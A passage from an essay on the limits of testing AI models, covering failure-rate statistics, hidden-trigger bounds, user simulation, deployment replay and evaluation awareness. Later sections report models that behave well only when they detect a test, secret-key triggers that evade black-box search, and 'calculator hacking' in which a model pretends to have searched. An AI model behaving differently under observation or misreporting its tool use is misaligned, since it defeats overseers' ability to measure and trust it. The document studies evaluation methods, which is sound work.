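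Shen argues from engineering and scientific practice that interpretability is not sufficient. A programmer may trust a very simple program after reading it, but larger programs need testing. Drugs likewise need trials even if the theory behind them is sound. Shen also cites results in computability theory that some questions about a program's behaviour cannot be answered from its code without running it. But these results don't favour testing, because running a program on finitely many inputs doesn't answer such questions in general either.

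The claim that understanding is not enough is well supported. The MoNLI study adds a further reason, since an explanation that covers 9% of a small dataset cannot replace a test on the rest. Whether running the model is enough depends on what "enough" means. Shen's probability is explicitly subjective, so any evidence yields a value for it, but not necessarily a reliable one. Before MoNLI existed, anyone could run BERT at will, but testers didn't know which inputs to try, and BERT's 90.8% on SNLI did not show that it would get nearly every negated item wrong.

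Shen distinguishes two situations, and the argument is much stronger in the second. In the first, a tester can draw many samples from the inputs that the contract covers. Running the model on them estimates its success directly, so an explanation adds little. In the second, the tester cannot obtain such samples, or the contract is vague, so the tester has to infer how the model will behave on inputs unlike those tried. That inference needs some assumption about how the model works, even if only that the model is too small to be Block's table. The medical devices belong to the first situation because their inputs are limited and well known. Their designers also understand how they work, even if the doctors and patients don't.

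Shen grants interpretability several advantages. It can reveal a likely failure with little or no data, and it can help people who have not yet defined exactly what they want from a model. It is especially useful for finding faults. If an analysis shows that an image classifier recognizes chocolate sauce by the spoon next to it, a user can expect mistakes on pictures of sauce without a spoon and confirm this with a few such pictures. A reassuring explanation is weaker evidence, because the model may still fail for reasons the analysis did not cover.

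Explanations can also create false confidence. Shen cites experiments in which people trusted a transparent model too much and became worse at correcting its mistakes. Someone who hears that researchers found the rule for negation inside BERT could easily overtrust the model too, unless they also hear that the finding covers 245 examples.

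## What a record of passed tests proves statistically

Shen's argument for relying on tests is strongest when the tester can sample the inputs the model will receive in use. A short calculation then shows how much a record of passed tests proves. If the tester can't sample those inputs, the same record may prove very little.

### From passed tests to a failure rate

Suppose a model fails on a fraction $p$ of its inputs in use. A tester draws $m$ inputs independently from the *deployment distribution*, the mix of inputs and conditions that the model meets in actual use, and the model passes every time. The probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^m$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. The tester can rule out, at the 95% level, every value of $p$ that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

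$$(1-p)^m = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/m} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{m} \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

After 3,000 passes, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore 0.1%. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce 10,000 failures. The real number may be far lower, but the tests don't show that. The tester would need 30 million passes to bring the limit down to one failure in 10 million uses.

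The 95% is a property of the method. It means that a model with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of producing this record. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this model's rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on how plausible high and low rates were before the tests.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If 3,000 items come from 30 templates, and all items from a template pass or fail together, the tester has in effect run 30 tests, and the limit is about 10%. It also assumes correct scoring. If the scorer detects only half of the failures, the limit doubles to $6/m$.

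A single failure raises the limit from $3/m$ to about $4.7/m$. If the developer fixes the fault and continues counting, the earlier passes come from a different model. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures seems able to rule this out. Language models are at least as prone to this problem. When McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on more HANS items, it began to reject valid conclusions it had previously accepted from passive sentences.

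### The standard for life-critical software

Engineers faced this arithmetic long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), put the usual requirement for life-critical systems at a failure probability of $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-9}$ for a mission of 1 to 10 hours. If a program fails on each input with probability $p$, the probability of at least one failure in $n$ inputs is

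$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A flight control program that processes 10 inputs per second handles 360,000 inputs in a ten-hour mission. To keep its probability of failure during the mission at $10^{-9}$, the program can have a failure probability of at most $2.78 \times 10^{-15}$ per input. A program that just met this requirement would run for about $10^{10}$ hours, on average, before its first failure. Testing would take more than a million years to reach that many hours with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

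Requiring no more than one failure per $10^9$ hours isn't excessive. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

They also work out what a clean record implies for the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a program which has run for $t_0$ hours without failure will run for another $t$ hours is

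$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. The same formula works approximately for separate uses instead of hours. After 3,000 passes, the chance that the next 10 million uses all succeed is about 0.03%. For a 95% chance, the tester would need 190 million passes.

An observer who already has good reason to trust the program can be more optimistic, but the reason has to be very strong. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the median time to failure is a million hours essentially has to believe it before the test starts. A developer's past record rarely justifies such a belief. If all $n$ earlier products of a development method met the requirement, and the observer had no opinion about the method beforehand, the probability that the next product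 will meet it is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Nine successes out of nine give 91%, and only if the new product resembles the old ones.

Fixing the faults found in testing doesn't close the gap either, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of operation.

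Systems that rarely act and that engineers can test quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same requirement needs only 16 days of testing. Language models share part of this advantage because a developer can run many copies at once. Showing a failure rate of at most $3 \times 10^{-9}$ per use takes a billion passes, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models process billions of queries a day.

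Computing power may therefore not be the main obstacle. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier article, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that faster computers have made very extensive simulated testing feasible, but say other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the procedure for judging outputs are completely trustworthy. Testing a language model this way would require judging a billion outputs, and the inputs would have to represent real use. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

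### When test inputs differ from real ones

The preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) drops the assumption that test inputs resemble the inputs a model receives in use. Some inputs, called *triggers*, make the model behave badly. Triggers make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs but at least a fraction $\delta$ of the inputs in use. A loss between 0 and 1 measures how bad each output is, and $L$ is the difference between the average loss on triggers and the average loss on other inputs. A *passive* tester draws $m$ inputs from the test distribution, observes the outputs and estimates the average loss in use.

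The argument compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives the same outputs except on triggers:

1. The probability that $m$ tests include no trigger is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$.
2. If they include none, the two models produce the same outputs, so the tester has no basis for giving them different estimates.
3. The two models' true average losses in use differ by at least $\delta L$, so the estimate must be wrong for at least one of them.

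Srivastava concludes that for any method of estimation, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Suppose one test input in 100,000 is a trigger, one input in five is a trigger in use, and the unsafe model always fails on triggers and never otherwise. Then $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, $\delta = 0.2$ and $L = 1$. With 10,000 tests, the expected error is at least

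$$\frac{0.2}{4} \times 0.99999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.045$$

The unsafe model fails in 20% of uses, yet it has a 90% chance of passing all 10,000 tests. By the $3/m$ rule, such a record would imply a failure rate of at most 0.03%. The rule is correct, but only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs.

The bound is also lower than it needs to be. If the tester gives both models the same estimate, the two errors add up to at least $\delta L$, so their average is at least $\delta L/2$. This direct argument gives a bound of $(\delta L/2)(1-\varepsilon)^m$, or about 0.09 in the example.

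The tester needs about $3/\varepsilon$ tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one trigger. This is the $3/m$ rule solved for $m$, and in the example it gives 300,000 tests.

| Tests | Chance of seeing a trigger | Srivastava's lower bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.045 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.018 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 0.0025 |

The last column reflects only how hard it is to tell the two models apart, not the error a real tester would make with that many tests. A tester who finds a trigger knows that the model can fail, but may not know whether triggers make up 20% of real inputs or 0.002%. The test results would look the same either way, and more tests from the same distribution wouldn't show which is true.

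### Which assumptions produce the result

The result concerns the worst case. Srivastava constructs the unsafe model for the proof and says the bounds don't imply that typical trained models behave like it. The proof also assumes that the unsafe model's fault doesn't show on other inputs, but real faults may be easier to notice. In one of Srivastava's examples, a customer drives a self-driving car in a snowy region, though its developers have hardly tested it in snow. A car that handles snow badly might also do poorly in sleet or heavy rain, which the tests may have included.

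Models that behave well only under test exist, at least when someone builds them on purpose. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, trained a small Llama model that complied perfectly when its input clearly indicated an evaluation but not when the same intent was only implicit. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but not how often it does so by accident. Santos-Grueiro concludes, much as Srivastava does, that good behaviour in a finite set of tests is consistent with several hypotheses about a model. He adds that tests can still reveal faults and measure compliance under the conditions tested.

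The most questionable part of Srivastava's argument is the comparison with testers who can look inside the model. The white-box tester, who uses a probe to detect when the model is reacting to a trigger, may sample inputs from the deployment distribution, while the black-box tester has no access to it. Srivastava concludes that white-box probing avoids the limits on black-box testing, but the two testers differ in their data as well as in their access to the model's internals.

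The white-box tester's advantage in the paper comes from having inputs from real use, not from the probe. Suppose both testers want to estimate the average loss in use to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. Srivastava's theorem for the white-box tester requires about 39,500 inputs from real use and as many test inputs, even if the probe never makes a mistake. A black-box tester who also had inputs from real use could run the model on them and average the losses. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava also uses, 738 inputs would be enough.

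The proof for the white-box tester also contains an error, in a formula meant to correct the measured losses for the probe's mistakes. Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time on both triggers and other inputs, and triggers make up 10% of inputs, with a loss of 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere. The formula then estimates the loss on triggers as 0.56 on average, instead of 1. This error doesn't affect the passive bound, which follows from the three steps above. A good probe might still find triggers before release, or flag failures that nobody can recognize from the output.

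### Testers who choose their inputs

A passive tester takes whatever the test distribution supplies. An *adaptive* tester picks each input in the light of earlier outputs, as people do when they look for a model's weaknesses. Srivastava's bound for adaptive testers is

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1 - m\varepsilon)$$

This bound contains $\varepsilon$ where the passive bound has $\delta$. In the example it is about 0.000002, some 20,000 times smaller than the passive bound. It is so small because Srivastava scatters the triggers at random to defeat every search strategy. Every input then has the same small chance of being a trigger, so real inputs are triggers just as rarely, on average, as test inputs are.

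Triggers can be common in use and still hidden from every search only if whoever supplies the real inputs knows something the tester doesn't. Srivastava argues that, under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, a model could contain triggers that the holder of a secret key can produce at will but no feasible black-box search would find.

Snow is a different kind of trigger because anyone who thinks of it can test for it. The passive bound applies to developers who sample from a poorly chosen test set without asking what it leaves out, and much less to a tester who knows the system's users and looks for missing conditions.

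### Reweighting towards real use

If a tester knows how test inputs and real inputs differ, the results can take account of the difference. The tester gives each test input $x$ a weight, equal to its probability in use divided by its probability in the test distribution, and averages the weighted losses:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{test}}(x_i)}\,\ell(x_i)$$

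Here $\ell(x_i)$ is the loss on test $i$. The estimate is correct on average if the tester knows both probabilities, every input that occurs in use can also occur in testing, and the right answer to an input is the same in testing and in use. In Hupkes and colleagues' terms, the only difference between testing and use must be a covariate shift.

Reweighting can't make up for inputs that the tests hardly contain. In the trigger example, each trigger gets a weight of $0.2/0.00001 = 20{,}000$. With 10,000 tests, the estimated failure rate is 0% if no trigger turns up, which happens 90% of the time, and 200% if one does. The average over many repetitions is the correct 20%, but no single estimate is close to it. Collecting more of the missing inputs is better. For example, a tester who knows that a fifth of journeys will be in snow can run a fifth of the tests in snow.

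Often the tester knows only that the test inputs are roughly like real ones. Srivastava gives a rule for this case. Let $\tau$ be the *total variation distance* between the distributions of test inputs and real inputs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs. The average loss in use then differs from the average loss in testing by at most $\tau L$. If $\tau$ is 0.01 and the model passes 3,000 tests, the upper limit on the failure rate in use rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. Even with unlimited tests, the limit would never fall below 1%.

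### Searching for rare failures

Another way to find rare failures is to search for them deliberately. Finding a failure proves that it can happen, but not how often it will happen in use. According to Jones and colleagues, a search can find failures too rare ever to matter, and it can miss common ones because it is aimed at the wrong place or stops too early.

Some methods combine a search with an estimate of probability. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a small Transformer ranks a particular token first when its inputs come from a precisely specified distribution. One of their approaches searches for inputs that produce the token and weights each one by its probability under that distribution. Another fits a probability distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolates from it. Both approaches beat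 plain random sampling, and the search did better than the extrapolation.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examined outputs with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. At these levels, a search for inputs that produce the token often finds none, and its estimate is then zero. A reader who sees only the estimate can't tell a failed search from proof that the output never occurs.

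To avoid this, Parulekar and Liu work with the vectors inside the model instead of text. Their method, an adaptation of *multilevel splitting*, divides a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. It starts with typical vectors, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, generates variants of these, and repeats with a stricter threshold. If one vector in ten passes each threshold, nine steps are enough to estimate a probability of $10^{-9}$.

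Parulekar and Liu's method assumes that a distribution fitted to the model's vectors describes them well even in the extremes. Wu and Hilton's earlier method splits each vector into two components and recombines components from different inputs, as if they were independent. Because the components are not fully independent, it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. Parulekar and Liu's method was usually more accurate when they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, but the earlier method could score better when they penalized underestimates much more heavily.

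These experiments used models with one, two or four layers, and they needed access to the model's internal vectors and a mathematical description of the inputs. Real users' inputs don't come with such a description, and a first token being a colon is a far simpler event than a model giving dangerous advice.

### Forecasts from near misses

A passed test can carry more information than the word "pass". A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that it refuses today may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. If $n$ queries have elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one failure is

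$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

With 10,000 queries at one in 10,000 each, that is 63%, although any one query looks safe.

The riskiest queries matter most, and a small test may not include them. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities often grow predictably as the number of queries increases. They convert each probability $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

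Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the share of queries falls by a factor of ten. If this pattern continues, one query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has at least 1.7%. The worst query in a deployment of 100,000 may therefore produce the harmful output about once in 60 attempts, although the test probably never produced it.

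Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts by generating up to 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Across these settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 86% of those from 900 queries to 90,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

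Underestimating the risk in one case out of three is a serious weakness for a safety forecast, and a factor of ten is a wide margin. In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, because the model computes that directly, but harmful advice can take many other forms. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers repeatedly and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere. The forecasts were still fairly accurate, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

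The method works only if the line continues beyond the data and test queries come from the same distribution as queries in use. Jones and colleagues checked the first condition for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, but not for billions of queries. To meet the second, they suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and users find new applications. In the example with triggers, the ten highest scores in most tests of 10,000 inputs would come from harmless inputs, so the forecast would extend the wrong line.

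### Repeated runs of the same tests

Repeated sampling also helps with ordinary benchmarks, where a single run is weak evidence of how reliably a model passes any one item. If all pass rates were equally plausible beforehand and a model passes an item once, the probability that its true pass rate on that item exceeds 90% is only 19%. It takes 28 passes in a row to raise that probability to 95%.

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, apply this reasoning to every item in a benchmark. They represent what the tester believes about an item's pass rate $\theta$ by a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for probabilities. After $r$ passes in $n$ runs, the belief changes from $\text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta)$ to

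$$\text{Beta}(\alpha + r,\ \beta + n - r)$$

On 27 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, a small OpenAI model passed 17 in a single run, or 63%. After repeated runs, its estimated average pass rate was 54%, and the most likely number of questions with a pass rate above 90% was six. An average can also hide a severe failure. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, another model refused most requests reliably, but there was an estimated 0.9 probability that it refused at least one request less than 2% of the time.

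Repeated runs are expensive, so Kher and colleagues use earlier results to choose which item to run next. Their program picks the item whose next result should most reduce uncertainty about how many items exceed a chosen pass rate. On GAIA and a benchmark of simulated household tasks, this needed 43% to 44% fewer runs on average than testing all items equally often. On JailbreakBench, it saved no runs at a threshold of 95%, because most items were almost always refused and all needed many runs to confirm. At thresholds of 80% or lower, it saved 54% to 84% of runs.

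The method assumes that the items are independent and the benchmark is fixed, so it can establish how reliably a model handles the benchmark's 100 requests but not how it would handle a new one. It reduces the resources needed for testing but does not make the tests more like real use.

### Proofs about limited sets of inputs

A guarantee that covers every input in a defined set doesn't require sampling real use. A tester could try the even/odd models on every number from 1 to 99. For larger sets, a mathematical proof can sometimes replace testing every input.

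*Randomized smoothing* is a method of this kind for classifiers, especially of images. The system adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most frequent label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the most frequent label has a probability $p_A$ above one half, then the smoothed classifier provably gives the same label for every input within a distance of

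$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

of the original, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Even an attacker who knows the system can't change the label with a smaller alteration.

The $3/m$ rule applies here too, because $p_A$ has to be estimated. If 3,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the 95% lower limit on $p_A$ is 0.999, and the guaranteed distance is about $3.1\sigma$. The calculation is sound because the tester generates the noise, so the test inputs come from exactly the distribution that the theorem requires. Someone testing a chatbot can almost never claim that the test inputs come from the same distribution as its users' inputs.

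The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original model, and covers only small changes to one input at a time. Those changes won't alter the label, but the label may be wrong. Versions of the method for text randomly replace or delete words, and their guarantees cover a limited number of word changes. They don't cover a request rewritten from scratch, and applying them to open-ended answers first requires defining which outputs count as the same.

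Proofs about whole programs have a similar limit. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of none that qualified. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

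## How test results compare with behaviour in use

Nobody can prove that a chatbot will handle every open-ended request well, so the practical value of a test score depends on how closely it matches results in use. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Grading on a Curve?* (2020), Potts called automated scores "indirect proxies" for developers' real goal of building a system that helps people achieve more. Since 2025, several studies have measured the same models on a test and with real users or under realistic conditions. The gaps they found came mainly from different inputs, different users, a scoring rule that missed something important, and changes in the tools and settings around the model.

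### The same questions with and without a person

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested two models on the same questions with and without a human user. They took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b first answered every question alone, 50 times each. Crowd workers then discussed each question with one of the two models and chose an answer. They could word their messages as they liked and earned ten cents for each right answer. The main analysis used 650 workers.

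In the usual MMLU format, the model must reply with a single letter. Across ten combinations of model and subject, the model's accuracy in that format differed from the accuracy of people using the model by an average of 21 percentage points. When the model could answer in its own words, the difference fell to 10 points, so about half of the gap came from the test format rather than from the users.

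Users lowered accuracy by leaving out information that the test prompt contained, but raised it by catching some of the model's mistakes. On the mathematics questions, people using GPT-4o did better than people working alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. People using Llama, which makes more mistakes for them to catch, did about as well as Llama alone. As a result, GPT-4o's lead over Llama shrank from 25 points in the free-answer test to between 5 and 9 points with users. The test ranked the models correctly but overstated how much the choice between them would matter to these users.

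The test was poor at predicting users' accuracy on individual questions. The correlation between the model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was about 0.45, whereas Chang and colleagues would have expected at least 0.88 if both had come from the same distribution. These users could see the whole question and its answer options. People who have to describe a problem of their own may leave out more information.

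### Simulated and real customers

Conversations with people are slow and expensive to collect, so testers often have a second language model play the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested this practice on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks for an airline and a shop. The model under test changes bookings or orders while following company rules, and a program compares the final state of the database with the expected one. The researchers had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the service agent throughout.

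The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks. Simulated customers tended to give every detail at once and seldom lost patience. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's.

The largest gap makes simulators look worse than they typically were. Zhou and colleagues also sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the differences in success rate:

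$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\big|\hat{p}_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat{p}_{\text{human}}(b)\big|$$

Here $S_b$ is the set of tasks at level $b$, $N$ is the number of tasks, and the two $\hat{p}$ are success rates with simulators and with people. The value was 0.081 between different groups of people, 0.096 for GPT-4o and 0.172 for GPT-5.1. By this measure, the best simulators were almost as close to people as people were to one another. But GPT-4o wrote very unlike a real customer, so the success rate with it as the simulator may have been about right for the wrong reasons, and nobody could have identified it as a good simulator without data from people. *Lost in Simulation*, a separate study on τ-bench, calls simulated users "unreliable proxies" for human ones in its title.

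The scoring rule caused a further disagreement. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that the scoring program had marked as failures to be successes, and 33% of those it had passed to be failures or only partial successes. Neither set of judgements is clearly right, because a customer can't see the database and may be content with a wrong booking, while the program may reject a different solution that a customer would accept. If people strayed from their instructions more often than simulators did, the scoring also explains part of the gap in success rates.

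### Passing tests and passing review

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software repairs, also relies on automatic scoring. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, compared the automatic scores with the judgments of people who maintain the software. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 repairs by five models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted, and rejected about a third of those.

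Because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below their automated scores on average. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the automated tests.

The software faults were the same in both measurements, so most of this gap comes from the scoring rule. Some of the repairs that maintainers rejected were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the fault. In this sample, only one of 27 issues had a repair that the tests rejected but the maintainers would have accepted. However, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* warns that tests written to check one specific change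 can be too strict.

The models also had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their code after a review, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and the gap may be different for current models.

A score for single repairs also doesn't show whether a model saves its users time. In an earlier METR trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR (2026) later put the slowdown with early 2025 tools at 20%. In early 2025, leading models could already complete 40% to 52% of the SWE-bench Verified issues by themselves.

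METR started a larger trial in August 2025 but considers its data unreliable. More developers now refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI. If the developers who gain most from the tools are the most likely to refuse, the trial will underestimate the benefit. A study of real use can therefore have an unrepresentative sample too.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can bring test inputs much closer to real ones by using their own users' past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The method works as follows:

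1. The developer draws conversations at random from recent traffic, removes identifying details and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. Another model checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as prohibited sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool.
4. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast. After release, the same check on real conversations shows how accurate it was.

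For GPT-5.4, the researchers revised their method after the release but fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They compared these forecasts with forecasts from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

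Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the outcome. A harder test is whether the forecasts are more accurate than assuming that each rate stays the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replay was closer than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better overall on the researchers' main measure. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer doesn't know in advance which categories those will be.

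The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own users' conversations. The biggest errors remained even with inputs from the right period, so the cause was a difference between the test software and the live system. Without such differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

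The successful predictions all used inputs from recent use of a similar product, measured the rate with the same grader before and after release, and concerned misbehaviour common enough to appear in the sample. When the researchers instead used WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In 64% of comparisons, replaying WildChat still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, where guessing would give 50%. This matters to outsiders because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they generally cannot get data from real use.

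The method covers only part of a model's use. The main experiments left out business customers, programs that call the model directly, and conversations with attached files. They also tested one reply at a time. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing a case.

Models that use tools are harder to replay, because a tool's response may depend on files or websites that have since changed. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, and tested the simulation on records of OpenAI employees' programming work. A judge model shown one real and one simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for real in 11.6% of cases. When the simulating model also had the original code, past tool responses and similar material, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

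OpenAI has since used simulations of this kind in its release reports. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is a forecast until someone compares it with the rates in actual use. OpenAI also warns in the card against treating error rates on deliberately difficult prompts as rates in ordinary traffic.

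### Evaluation awareness

A test with realistic tasks can still differ from real use because the model may be able to tell that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. They measure it by asking a model to classify a conversation as a test or real use, or by checking whether the reasoning it writes before answering mentions being tested.

If a model's behaviour depends on whether it recognises that it is being tested, its failure rate under test is not an estimate of its failure rate in use. The test rate may be too low or too high. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave better because it is under observation or worse because a simulated action has no consequences. A larger test doesn't help, because every added item has the same defect. Reweighting the results towards real use doesn't help either. If all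 test inputs contain a sign that real inputs lack, none of them could occur in use, so the correct weight for each is zero.

Williams and colleagues measured how far GPT-5.2 distinguished tests from use. The second column of the table shows how often the model classified a conversation as a test when asked. The last two columns show how often the model, in its written reasoning, mentioned a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and how often it considered how someone would grade or monitor its work.

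| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Considers grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

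The high values in the second column do not necessarily mean that the model noticed anything while working on the task, because the question itself raises the possibility of a test. The model's explanations often mentioned obvious features such as exam-style questions. But the differences in the other columns appeared even when the model was not asked about testing, and replayed conversations were close to real use on all three measures.

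Li and colleagues asked 12 models to classify 746 conversations, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions per conversation, and the conversation's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. For each model, they then calculated the chance that a random test conversation scores higher than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors.

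They also found a bias that affects replay. Every judge rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use, and which model wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in scores. The effect persisted when the judging model rewrote up to nine of the last messages. The comparison in the table could not reveal this bias because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas in a real forecast a new model has to continue an older model's conversations.

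Written remarks about being tested probably understate how well a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal states of all six models examined, although over 93.9% of outputs contained no sign of awareness. As in the MoNLI study, the probes' success doesn't show that the models use this information. The probes may also have detected only a difference in style between the two sets of prompts.

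Reports on recent models suggest that the problem is growing. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In June 2026, Anthropic described the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 as significantly higher than in earlier models. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting. These figures come from different tests and graders, so they don't form a single trend. Even for one model, Claude Opus 4.8, two of Anthropic's measures moved in opposite directions, according to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*.

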